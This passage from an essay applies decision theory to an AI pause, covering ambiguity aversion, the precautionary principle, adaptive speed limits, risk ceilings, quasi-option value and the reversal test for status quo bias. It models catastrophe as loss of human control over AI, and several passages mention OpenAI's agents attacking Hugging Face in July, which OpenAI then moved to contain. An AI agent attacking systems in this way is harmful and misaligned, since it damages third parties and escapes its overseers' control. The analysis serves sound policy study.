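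A player who foresees this would rather not hear the news. If she doesn't hear it, she holds D and has a two-thirds chance of winning, but if she does, she ends up with C, which at worst gives her a one-third chance. By her own rule, she should pay up to about $33 to stop the assistant from telling her. Someone with a single probability for each colour would never pay to avoid free information, because she could ignore it.

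The player could avoid the reversal by sticking to black. But then her choice depends on what she would have won if the ball had been yellow, even though yellow has been ruled out. Another player who never had a bet on yellow would choose red in the same position. Al-Najjar and Weinstein count this sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs as another absurdity.

The adviser from the earlier example could face the same problem. Suppose she knows that a pause has exactly a 50% chance of succeeding. As in Case B, it is worth 90 if it succeeds and 40 if it fails, so its value is 65. Continuing is worth 60 under her worst estimate, so she recommends the pause. A colleague then offers her a free report on whether a rival government has replaced its chief negotiator. There is a 50% chance that it has. She knows that the pause's chance of success is 90% in one case and 10% in the other, but not which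 is which.

Whichever answer the report gives, her range for the pause becomes 10% to 90%. The pause's worst value falls to 45, so she recommends continuing. Because either answer would change her advice, she should not read the report under her rule. A government that makes decisions this way could have a reason to refuse evidence about its own policy.

### Admitting ignorance

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) defend ambiguity aversion in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* They argue that a person without information can only choose a single probability arbitrarily, so it is more rational for her to admit that she lacks the information than to pretend that she has it. They see rationality as a compromise between being consistent and being able to justify one's beliefs, much like the compromises people make in moral dilemmas.

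If the adviser settles on her midpoint estimate of 0.21 for the chance of catastrophe, all her choices will be consistent and she will welcome every free report. But nothing she knows about AI supports 0.21 over 0.31. At 0.31 her choices would be just as consistent, and she would give the opposite advice.

A consistent person can also hold on to a bad belief despite evidence against it. *Rationality of Belief* describes a student who is certain that he is a supremely gifted economist. When he fails his exams, he revises his beliefs by the standard rule and concludes that his professors are not clever enough to understand him. He may satisfy all of Savage's axioms, but most people would call him deluded.

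Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) concede in *Rejoinder* that the standard method does not tell people what makes a belief reasonable or how to form one, and they credit Bewley, Gilboa and Schmeidler with exposing this gap. The remaining dispute is whether a person should fill the gap with her best guess or change the way she decides.

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, takes a position between them. He agrees that the literature has not shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational, but thinks a rational person would look for robust options instead of avoiding ambiguity. Robust choice depends on which options are available, so in his view it may break the usual consistency conditions.

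Under the regret rule, adding an option that the adviser rejects can change her choice between the others. In Case A she recommends continuing, because her largest regret is 10 for continuing and 28 for pausing. Suppose engineers then offer an emergency defence programme that would be worth 95 if the chance of catastrophe is 0.40 but only 20 if it is 0.02. The largest regret for continuing rises to 35, so she recommends the pause, although she rejects the programme. A critic would say that an option she rejects should not change her choice. Nehring's defence is that the robustness of a choice depends on how it compares with what else she could have done.

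A simple rule of avoiding unknown odds is harder to defend than either maxmin or robustness. In *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion*, Jabarian (2019) imagines two draws from an urn, with the first ball put back before the second draw. The player wins if the colours match. If the urn has 50 black and 50 white balls, the chance of winning is 50%. If the mix of black and white is unknown, the chance is 50% if the mix is even and higher otherwise. With 30 black and 70 white balls, for example, it is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. A player who avoids the unknown urn only because she cannot calculate the odds therefore makes a mistake.

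Jabarian argues against the view of the philosophers Thomas Rowe and Alex Voorhoeve that exposing other people to unknown odds is a moral drawback in itself. In his example, a doctor chooses between a familiar medicine and an untested one for a patient who could go blind. This bears on an AI pause because officials would choose on behalf of everyone else. But the example does not count against the maxmin rule, because a maxmin chooser compares worst cases, and the unknown urn's worst case, 50%, is no worse than the familiar urn's.

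The objections to ambiguity aversion therefore matter more for some people than for others. Someone who makes one large decision and expects little further news loses little by planning for the worst. A regulator who will receive evidence every few months has more to lose, because planning for the worst can lead to reversed decisions and a reluctance to look at new evidence.

### When does precaution make sense?

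In law, people usually defend caution when the odds are unknown by citing the precautionary principle, which holds roughly that governments should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against a threat of serious and irreversible harm. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) apply it to AI in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. Scientists disagree about the probability that AI will cause human extinction, but Druzin and colleagues argue that it is not zero and that states therefore have a duty under international law to regulate. That duty does not determine whether the regulation should be a pause, a safety case or something milder.

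The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered a more exact version in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He uses a stricter rule than the one the adviser has followed so far. Under Gardiner's maximin, a person compares the worst outcomes of her options and ignores their probabilities altogether. In Case A, the worst outcome of continuing is 0 and the pause guarantees 70, so she would pause even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a million. Nobody should follow such a rule everywhere, since it would forbid crossing the road. Gardiner defends it only under certain conditions, most of which he takes from the philosopher John Rawls:

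- People cannot assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
- They care relatively little about what they could gain above the level that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they reject could lead to outcomes that they cannot accept.
- The outcomes they consider are realistic.

**Reliable probabilities.** The choice about AI seems to meet this condition, since forecasters disagree widely and a change of wording easily moved researchers' answers. Huw Price, a philosopher who has led research centres on existential risk and AI, doubts that the lack of firm numbers is special to AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) compares the AI case with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers had aimed for a failure risk of 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at around 1 in 100, and neither group had large trials to go on. Price thinks decision-makers have to work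 with rough and disputed expert estimates. If he is right, a person can weigh those estimates rather than ignore probabilities.

Price's main argument is that the worse an outcome would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. As a crude limit for a threat to the whole species, he suggests the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, about 1 in 10 million. Nearly every published estimate of the risk from AI is far higher. One objection is that people could then rule out anything by claiming it might cause a large enough harm, however unlikely. Price answers that this does not apply to AI, because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. But his limit only helps people decide which dangers to examine, and someone can examine a danger and still decide that the benefits outweigh it.

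**Gains above the guaranteed level.** People disagree most about this condition. Many would say that their lives are good enough without superintelligence. A patient who will die without a new treatment would not, and Bostrom's argument for accepting high risks also depends on enormous gains. The risk the adviser accepts depends heavily on the size of the gains. If the pause is worth 70, she accepts a chance of catastrophe of up to 30% when the best outcome is worth 100, about 7% when it is worth 75, and 99% when it is worth 7,000.

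Economists have found the same dependence in growth models. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask what a planner who cared about human welfare would do about transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. If the planner cannot reduce the risk of extinction to zero, she may prefer not to develop such AI. The result reverses only if the benefit people get from consumption can grow without limit, and even then the planner would spend a great deal to lower the risk. Growiec and Prettner think it is more realistic that this benefit has a limit, but that is a claim about what people value, which no test of an AI system could settle.

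Human extinction is clearly an unacceptable outcome, but maximin favours a pause only if the pause avoids outcomes that are as bad. If careful developers stop and careless ones go on to cause the same catastrophe, both options have a worst outcome of 0 and maximin favours neither. A pause would meet the condition of avoiding such outcomes much more easily if it covered every capable developer and inspectors could verify it than if it applied in only one country.

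The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a more general version of this last difficulty in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that the strong form of the precautionary principle, which treats any possible harm as a reason to stop, rules out regulating, not regulating and every position between them. Regulating a technology may itself cause harm by delaying its benefits or by pushing people towards something more dangerous. Sunstein thinks people find guidance in the principle only because they overlook some of the risks. One reason he gives is loss aversion, since people notice what a new technology could take from them more readily than the benefits they would miss without it.

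With AI, this could favor either pausing or continuing, because which risks a person overlooks depends on what she treats as the status quo. Sunstein's objection is weaker against Gardiner, who limits maximin to cases where one option has an acceptable worst outcome. Sunstein accepts special caution about catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that people also count the risks of the precaution.

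### Uncertainty as a reason to go ahead

Some people, such as the economist Tyler Cowen, draw the opposite lesson from unknown odds. In a March 2023 post on his blog Marginal Revolution, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, he argued that no one who saw the first printing presses could have predicted what they would do to religion, science or war. In his view, people who describe in detail how AI will destroy humanity are claiming foresight that nobody has had about a technology of this importance. He saw extinction as one of many possible futures, each of them remote.

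Cowen also answers the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He says everyone is already on board. Americans have lived through several decades with little radical technological change and no serious rival to their country's power, but he thinks this calm is ending whatever they decide about AI. He argues that if the United States held back, other countries, including China, would continue. Since no option leads back to a stable world, he concludes that people should go ahead and deal with problems as they arise.

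Scott Alexander replied within days in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, objecting to the inference from "nobody knows what will happen" to "it will be fine". If astronomers saw a huge alien starship approaching Earth, no one could predict what its crew would do, and few people would find that reassuring. He argued that someone with no information about a claim should give it a probability of about 50%, not near zero, and that giving catastrophe a low probability requires some evidence that it is unlikely.

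Both arguments have a weakness. Alexander's 50% depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. A person who lists only "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" gets one half, while a person who lists ten futures, one of them catastrophic, gets one tenth. Gilboa and colleagues objected to this arbitrariness. Cowen's point that each specific future is unlikely does not show that catastrophe is unlikely, because many improbable routes could lead to it.

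Cowen's conclusion depends on the claim that holding back would be about as uncertain as continuing, and could end about as badly. Uncertainty about AI alone is not enough. Suppose the adviser knows nothing about the chance of catastrophe from continuing, so that *p* could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Continuing is then worth 50 at the midpoint and 0 at worst. If a pause is worth a sure 70, both methods favour it, as Alexander would expect. Now suppose that the pause could also end in catastrophe, and that she is equally ignorant about that chance. If the pause is worth 90 when things go well, its midpoint value is 45 and its worst value is 0. The options then tie under the maxmin rule, and the midpoint slightly favours continuing.

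### A speed limit that follows the evidence

Cowen and Alexander argue mainly about whether to go ahead, while several economists have asked how fast to go when people learn about the danger along the way. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by doing, in which a company finds out more by building or using the technology on a larger scale, from learning by waiting, in which time alone brings new evidence. The first may do lasting damage, and the second delays the benefits.

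In the model, the technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which at the start. A company decides how far to scale it up and cannot scale it back down. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, perhaps much more. It captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm than society does, so it is too willing to take risks. The regulator can use any mix of taxes and limits.

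Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, in the worst case, the regulator can do no better than to cap how far the technology is scaled up and adjust the cap as news arrives. She sets the cap at the level she would choose herself, given what she knows and expects to learn, and charges nothing below it.

A small example shows why the cap works. Suppose society gains 10 from scaling up if the technology is good and loses 30 if it is bad, while the company gains or loses 10. Society should go ahead if the chance of harm is below 25%, but the company wants to go ahead if it is below 50%. The regulator estimates the chance at 20% and permits the next step.

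- If the company privately learns that the chance is 60%, it holds back, and society benefits because it would have wanted the same.
- If the company learns that the chance is 40%, it goes ahead although society should not. But the regulator, who still thinks the chance is 20%, would have gone ahead too.

The company is more willing to take risks than society is, so whenever it chooses to go slower than the cap, society is better off. Society therefore does at least as well on average as it would if the regulator ran the project herself. She could not promise more, because the company might not know anything she doesn't.

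Unlike many regulations, the speed limit also does not leave the regulator wishing later that she could change it. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that if the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that keeps its worst-case guarantee and never gives the regulator reason to abandon it. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), found a comparable guarantee for a fixed tax on research up to a hard quota, and found that rules without such a guarantee can perform very badly when the company learns in the least favourable way.

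This worst case differs from the adviser's. Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator is uncertain about how the company learns and what it wants, but she has one agreed probability that the technology is bad, which she needs to set the cap. Without it, two regulators who consider any probability from 2% to 40% reasonable could set very different limits and each claim to be following the theorem.

A speed limit becomes a pause whenever the cap stops rising. In the example, this would happen if new evidence raised the regulator's estimate from 20% to 30%. Development could resume once the estimate fell again, much as under a conditional pause. The waiting periods Amodei proposed in the second part of his essay have a fixed length, so they are not adaptive in this sense unless legislators revise them as evidence comes in.

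Koh and Sanguanmoo judge in hindsight that the 2023 call for a pause was premature, because more powerful systems had caused no significant harm and had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. By their reasoning, an event like that should affect the cap.

### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

A speed limit allows the regulator to slow down for as long as the evidence requires, but governments also worry about losing their lead over a rival. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines whether a regulator can promise to limit both the danger and the delay. The answer depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

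In the model, a company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and paying customers. The model covers the period from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it surpasses top human experts at nearly every intellectual task. Each month carries some risk of catastrophe, defined as irreversible loss of human control. Part of that risk comes from using an AI model of a given capability, and it continues during a pause. The rest comes from advancing to a stronger AI model, and it stops when development stops. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers both risks.

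The regulator promises that the monthly danger will stay below a ceiling and that no milestone will arrive more than a fixed number of months late. She must keep both promises at every level of research productivity she cannot rule out. Like the maxmin chooser, she plans for the least favourable estimate in her range, but her estimates are of how well safety research works.

Gan took the main numbers from judgements by the AI Futures Project, not from data. At full speed the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. The deadline allows 12 extra months, about the time a rival would need to catch up if the leader halted. The ceiling is about 4.8% a month for the industry as a whole, or 1.6% for each of three companies.

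The main condition follows in a few steps. Without any safety knowledge, merely operating the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Safety research must therefore halve the danger about 5.8 times, since 2 to the power 5.8 is about 57. If all computing power goes to safety, and safety research is as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgements imply, one halving takes 2.9 months. The whole task takes at least 17.2 months, and the regulator has 18 + 12 = 30. But if research were less than 17.2 ÷ 30 = 0.57 times as productive, even 30 months would be too few. In symbols,

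minimum time = ln(unprotected danger ÷ ceiling) ÷ (fastest growth of safety knowledge).

Therefore, if a regulator cannot rule out a productivity below 0.57 of the assumed value, no rule will let her promise both things. If she can rule out nothing, she cannot guarantee that danger will stay below the final model's unprotected level. This resembles the paralysis Sunstein describes, since she would be insisting on safety against every possible harm from both danger and delay.

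Passing this test is not enough, because the company also needs computing power to develop the final model. Gan's solution is for the company to stop capability research for a year and put all its computing power into safety. Its stock of chips grows during that year, so it can then repeat the original development path with a smaller share of them and keep using the rest for safety. With this policy, the company keeps both promises if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results do not settle the question.

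| | Chance of catastrophe | Customer services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed, at the assumed productivity | 75% | None |
| A year of learning, then replay, at the assumed productivity | 2% | 13% |
| The same policy at 0.69 of the assumed productivity | 8% | 13% |
| Cheapest policy of this kind that works at the assumed productivity | 8% | 4.1% |

The cheapest policy pauses capability research for only seven and a half months. The policy that plans for less productive safety research costs customers three times as much over five years, and they would receive nothing for the first two years. Better evidence about how well safety research works would lower this cost of planning for a worse case.

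In this scenario, worst-case planning recommends a pause in which the company's chips go to safety research. If the company instead used them all to serve customers, safety knowledge would grow at less than a fifth of the pace. The pause works best at the very start, when 12 months of safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe by 60 percentage points. Bostrom, by contrast, prefers a pause just before full deployment. He and Gan differ mainly about how safety research works. If stronger models made the research three times as productive, and half of the early knowledge became useless as AI advanced, Gan's best starting point for the pause would move to about the ninth month.

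Slowing down can also raise the risk. If safety research produced no knowledge, requiring minimum shares of computing power for safety and customers would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models would be in use for longer. Making companies do their research with older models would raise it by 16.8 points. The waiting period in Amodei's proposal is a rule of the second type, though much shorter than the 21-month lag in Gan's calculation.

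There are good reasons not to rely on the exact figures. The model assumes that companies obey, that assessors can measure the monthly danger, and that the chip supply grows whatever the rules. It represents the rival only as a deadline. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive the algebra and write the code, then checked the output. The condition on time is simple enough to check by hand, but the percentages for catastrophe depend on the judgements behind them. The ceiling also gives less protection than it seems to, since a danger of just under 4.8% a month for 30 months would mean a 77% chance of catastrophe.

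### What people learn while they wait

Economists disagree about how fast to adopt AI mainly because they make different assumptions about how society learns about the risks and whether people can undo harm. In Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), society learns about the risks over time, and the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually and speed up later. In Joshua Gans's *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025), society learns by using AI, which generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it.

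We can separate these assumptions using the adviser's example. Suppose she uses her midpoint estimate of 0.21, so that ambiguity aversion plays no part. She can continue now, or pause for a year and then decide. Waiting a year lowers the value of going ahead by 3 points, except in a catastrophe, which is worth 0 either way. During the year, researchers may find out for certain whether the technology is dangerous. If they find that it is, she keeps the pause, worth 70. Otherwise, she goes ahead.

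If the harm is irreversible, continuing now is worth 79. Waiting is worth 0.79 × 97, or 76.6, if researchers learn nothing, and 0.79 × 97 + 0.21 × 70, or 91.3, if they learn the truth. She does better by waiting if the chance of learning the truth is above (79 − 76.6) ÷ (91.3 − 76.6), about 16%.

| If the technology turns out to be dangerous | Value of continuing now | Chance of learning the truth needed to justify a year's pause |
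|---|---|---|
| Nobody can undo the harm (worth 0) | 79 | 16% |
| People can undo most of it (worth 50) | 89.5 | 62% |
| People can undo all of it (worth 70) | 93.7 | No chance is high enough |

A person with no special dislike of unknown odds can therefore have a strong case for a temporary pause, if the harm would be permanent and the pause would probably teach her something. She would reject a pause if she expected to learn nothing from it, or if she thought developers could safely withdraw a system that went wrong. Many arguments over an AI pause that seem to be about attitudes to risk may instead be about whether a pause would teach us anything and whether the harm could be undone.

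For AI, the answers vary with the type of harm. A company can withdraw a chatbot that gives bad advice, and people learn about its faults mainly by using it, so waiting would teach them little. Nobody could undo a loss of control over superintelligence, and learning about it from experience could be fatal. Some harms fall in between, such as the July attack on Hugging Face, which exposed a danger that OpenAI then moved to contain. Cowen's advice to deal with problems as they arise suits the chatbot, and Gardiner's conditions fit a loss of control much better.

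How much researchers learn during a pause also depends on what the pause stops. Halting all new models would slow the learning that justifies the pause if safety researchers need ever stronger models to make progress, but not if they still have years of work to do on current ones.

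## How can people test their own view for status quo bias?

People who agree that a loss of control over AI would be permanent, and that a pause would teach researchers something, can still lean towards whatever arrangement is already in place. They will probably not notice this in themselves, just as most of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's students did not. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a way for people to check their own opinions for this bias. The test helps them find where their view needs an explanation, but it does not settle which option is better.

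### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord devised the test for the debate about human enhancement. Suppose scientists found a safe and affordable way to raise human intelligence. Some critics expect that the consequences would be bad overall, perhaps because cleverer people would get bored more quickly or invent worse weapons. The test has four steps:

1. A person judges that raising intelligence would do more harm than good.
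2. She asks herself whether lowering it, by an equally safe method, would do more good than harm.
3. If she thinks that lowering it would be harmful too, she has to explain why neither change could improve on the present level.
4. If she cannot explain it, she has reason to suspect that she prefers the present level because it is the present one.

The present level of something is unlikely to be the best one by coincidence. If the best level is equally likely to lie anywhere on a scale from 0 to 100, and today's level is 50, the chance that the two are within two points of each other is 4%. Coincidences do happen, though, and some present levels have good reasons behind them. Bostrom and Ord accept that making everyone four inches taller might bring no net benefit, since clothes, buildings and vehicles fit people's present heights.

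They add in a footnote that the test gives a less definite verdict on large changes. On the same scale, the chance that the best level is within 20 points of today's is 40%, so it would be no great coincidence if it were. This matters for AI because people usually argue about large steps. Someone who opposes both superintelligence and a return to the systems of 2023 has not claimed that today's AI is the best possible. They may think that slightly more capable systems would be better, so they should apply the test to the next model instead. The philosopher Steve Clarke also thinks the test is useful in fewer situations than its inventors believed (Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*).

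### Today's level and today's pace

Someone who would hold AI at today's level can ask whether she would also go back to the level of three years ago, roughly that of GPT-4. If she would, she passes this test, because she thinks less capable AI would be better and a pause is the closest she can get. A person who concluded from the attack on Hugging Face that present systems are already too dangerous could hold this view.

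A person who wants to pause AI now but would not go back to earlier systems has to say why AI should stop at this level. That today's systems are tolerable is not enough, because she could have said the same at many earlier levels. Suppose she wanted to stop at GPT-4 in 2023, wants to stop at today's systems now, and would refuse to return to GPT-4. The level she considers best has then risen along with the systems. She may have learned that the models in between were safe enough, but she might learn the same about the next ones. She needs a reason specific to the next step, for example that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

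Someone content with today's pace can ask whether a faster pace would be better. If she thinks so, she passes the test, because she wants more speed than she can get. If she thinks both a faster and a slower pace would be worse, she has to explain why this one is right. Competition explains why companies move at this speed, but not why the speed is good for everyone else. Companies may go too fast because other people bear part of the harm, or too slowly because they don't collect all the benefits of an advance such as a cure. These two errors would have to cancel out almost exactly for the present pace to be the best one. If she was content with the pace of 2023 and is equally content with a faster one now, her preferred pace may also have shifted with the actual one.

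People who want AI to slow down pass the test. The 64% in AP-NORC's poll who said that AI is developing too quickly presumably think a slower pace would be better and a faster one worse, so they don't have to explain the coincidence of the present pace being the best one. Bostrom and Ord make the same point about the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should accept their children as they come. Sandel seems to want parents to have less influence over their children's traits than they have now, so his view may pass. People who want faster AI also pass. Of those who gave an opinion on pace, only those who chose "about right" need to explain that coincidence.

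A person who wants AI development to slow down but not stop prefers a pace between zero and the present one, so her view about pace does not favor the status quo. She could still be wrong for other reasons, such as overestimating the danger. If she supports a pause that would keep AI at today's level, she still has to explain why that level is better than a higher or lower one.

### The double reversal test

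A person can often answer the reversal test by pointing to the drawbacks of change itself, so Bostrom and Ord devised a second test that takes those drawbacks into account. In their example, a poison enters the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Scientists can offset it with a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by the same amount, and most people would want them to use it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, and if nobody does anything, people will become more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. Almost no one would add new poison to the water to prevent this. Yet the result is the same as if scientists had used the therapy in a world without poison. Bostrom and Ord conclude that anyone who gives these two answers has a strong initial reason to favor the therapy even without the poison.

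The story works because "status quo" can mean either the present level of intelligence, which people protect when the poison appears, or whatever happens if nobody intervenes, which they accept when the poison disappears.

A person who thinks today's pace of AI is best could run the test in both directions. Suppose a chip shortage is about to halve the pace, and governments can cancel the effect by funding research. If she wants them to, she can then imagine that the shortage ends while the funding continues, so AI advances at twice today's pace. If she would not cut the funding, she has a strong initial case for introducing it now. Next, suppose a breakthrough is about to double the pace, and a tax on computing power would cancel the effect. If she wants the tax, she can imagine that the breakthrough's effect runs out while the tax remains, which halves the pace. If she would keep the tax,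 she has a similar case for introducing it now. If she would remove both the funding and the tax, her answers are consistent with a belief that today's pace is about right.

A simpler question reverses the status quo and leaves out the poison. Suppose a verified worldwide pause has held for five years, and researchers still don't know whether more capable AI would be safe. Would she lift the pause?

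| Choice today | Would keep the five-year-old pause | Would lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Consistent, if she wants an open-ended halt | Has to say what five years changed |
| Continue | Has to say why she keeps whichever option is in place | Consistent |

People who would support a pause in one case but not the other may have a reason for the difference. Someone who would pause now but lift the pause later might want to give governments time to write rules. Someone who would continue now but keep the pause later might worry that chips had improved so much in five years that restarting would be more dangerous than continuing is today.

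### When the change itself is dangerous

Some reasons for preferring the status quo are better than others. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, the philosopher Nebel (2015) lists reasons that critics of status quo bias usually reject, including how long something has existed, how much people have already invested in it, and omission bias. The money companies have spent on data centres would not justify continuing AI development, and the effort campaigners had put into winning a halt would not justify keeping it. Nebel says the costs of a transition often do justify the status quo. The usual example is the United States, which might be better off with the metric system but would find it expensive to switch.

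With AI, the transition could do far more than financial harm, since developers would be training systems whose properties nobody knows yet. A slower pace spreads the same steps over more months. As in Gan's model, this alone does not make the steps safer, and it prolongs the danger from the models already in use.

Suppose using the best available models carries a 0.5% risk of catastrophe each month, and the steps to superintelligence carry a 20% risk in total. The overall risk is about 27% if the steps take 18 months and about 31% if they take 30 months. But if safety research in the extra year halves the 20% risk, the overall risk falls to about 23%. The danger of the transition is therefore a good reason never to make it, or to make it more safely, but not merely to postpone it.

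Supporters of continued development can also give this reason, because starting and ending a pause are transitions. The usual worry is compute overhang, the sudden jump that Astral Codex Ten described. The size of the jump depends on the rules for restarting. In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples in a year, so a company that restarted after a year could repeat its original path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. If regulators held it to that path, there would be no jump.

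### What nobody can undo

Another good answer is that some steps are permanent, while waiting keeps the choice open. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked this out for wilderness in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Suppose a planner can build a dam worth 100 in a valley. Left wild, the valley is equally likely to be worth 40 or 140, so its average value is 90. If she doesn't expect to learn more, she should build. But if she will soon find out the valley's true value, she should wait, then build if it is worth 40 and leave it wild if it is worth 140. Waiting gives her an average of (100 + 140) ÷ 2 = 120.

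The extra 20 is the quasi-option value, the value of the information she gains by delaying an irreversible decision. According to the OECD, it exists only where there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. Arrow and Fisher concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict the activity somewhat, which is less strict than forbidding it.

The adviser's earlier case for a one-year pause rested on quasi-option value. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that time may also let people reduce the danger through safety research or new institutions, which may be harder once a technology is used on a large scale. But the argument does not favour a permanent ban, which gives up the option to develop AI later.

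Waiting can also do irreversible harm. A country may not regain a lost lead, and a delayed cure comes too late for people who die in the meantime. The pause itself may be hard to lift. In the earlier example, the adviser uses a 21% chance of catastrophe and values continuing now at 79. A year's pause is worth about 84 if it has an even chance of revealing whether the technology is dangerous. But suppose the pause might become permanent whatever researchers find, and that outcome is worth only 70. If the chance of a permanent pause exceeds about 36%, she does better by continuing. Barnett's range of 10% to 50% for a halt of more than ten years includes that figure, so people who accept this argument for a pause could still disagree about whether it outweighs the risk that the pause never ends.

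Uncertainty is a weaker reason to keep the status quo if there is no chance to learn more. Bostrom and Ord argue that such uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses from a change exceed the expected gains, since a change can also turn out better than anyone foresaw. Someone who follows the maxmin rule would disagree, but would also have to consider the worst case under the status quo.

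### Valuing what already exists

People may also want to keep something because it is valuable and already theirs to look after. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), the political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a bias towards keeping what has value, even when people could replace it with something more valuable. Nebel illustrates the idea with the biblical story of Job, who loses his children and later has ten more. Job still has reason to regret the loss, because his children were not interchangeable.

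Nebel uses Cohen's principle to argue that a preference for the status quo is sometimes fully rational. Someone who opposes both raising and lowering human intelligence could say that either change would damage existing ways of life. Nebel says this only partly defends the preference, because the reasons for a change may still be stronger.

At the adviser's midpoint estimate, continuing is worth 79 and the pause 70. If she adds 10 points to the pause because the way of life it would protect already exists, the pause is worth 80 and she would recommend it. If she adds only 5, she would still recommend continuing.

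The principle supports a pause most clearly when people want to protect professions, crafts or institutions that advanced AI might replace. But the sick people whom advanced AI might save also exist already, and healthy people born later would not make up for losing them. Some people also value scientific research as a tradition. Nebel notes that the principle gives no reason to preserve injustice or harm, so it cannot justify keeping diseases that AI might cure.

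One objection is that the bias switches sides once a change has happened. Bader (2013), reviewing Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other*, points out that a replacement also becomes an existing thing of value. The adviser would then have to regret the arrival of advanced AI beforehand and be glad of it, or at least not mind it, afterwards. This would explain why someone who opposed introducing a pause might also oppose lifting it five years later, but it makes the principle a poor guide to which world is better.

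In *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, Joel Janhonen defends the bias differently, suggesting that the emotional leaning behind it probably has some lasting adaptive value. Bostrom and Ord had answered a related argument by noting that evolution adapted people to an environment that has since changed, and that it favours reproduction over wellbeing. Their reply seems even stronger for AI, since no earlier generation had to decide how capable its machines should be.

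### Checks to make before choosing

One test is to reverse which option is the status quo. "Companies are training more capable systems; should governments stop them?" becomes "No company may train more capable systems; should governments let them start?" A person who prefers a different policy in each version should look for a reason, such as the cost of switching. If she finds none, the wording has probably influenced her.

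A person testing her own view should describe the worst cases of pausing and continuing in equal detail, including a catastrophe that happens despite a pause, because a vague worst case is easy to ignore. Bostrom and Ord observe that people may find the possible harms of a new technology easier to imagine than its benefits, so she should describe the best cases too.

Finally, the adviser should write down what evidence would change her choice in each direction. Suppose she would stop ongoing development only if she became confident that the chance of catastrophe was above 40%, and would end an existing halt only if she became confident that it was below 20%. If her break-even point is 30% and the drawbacks of switching add a margin of 3 points either way, her values justify stopping above 33% and restarting below 27%. The drawbacks of switching therefore explain only 6 of the 20 points between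 her thresholds. She may have other reasons for the remaining 14, such as expecting to learn more, but if not, they measure her status quo bias. If no evidence would change her choice, it probably depends on her values or attachments rather than on the facts about AI.

It is less clear whether exercises like these reduce the bias. Bostrom and Ord cite experiments that show its strength, including one in which California electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of those with reliable service chose the combination they already had, and fewer than 6% chose the one that customers with unreliable service had. The customers with unreliable service were almost as likely to keep theirs. But Bostrom and Ord report no experiment in which people became less biased after taking the reversal test. They infer that if someone's judgement changes after the test,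 bias had affected it before, but the question itself may have influenced the new judgement, as the wording of a poll can.

White et al. found that defaults have less influence on people who take longer to decide. This is indirect support for the reversal test, because working through one takes time. However, those people may have differed from quick deciders in other ways, and the choices were much simpler than whether to pause AI development.

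Researchers could check whether the reversal test reduces status quo bias by adding it to the proposed poll experiment on status quo labels. Half of the people who read each label would take the reversal test before answering. The laboratory formula predicts a 17-point gap in support between the two labels, and detecting a drop to half that size would take about 1,000 people in each of the four groups. If the reversal test shifted support for a pause equally under both labels, it would have changed people's opinions without reducing the bias.
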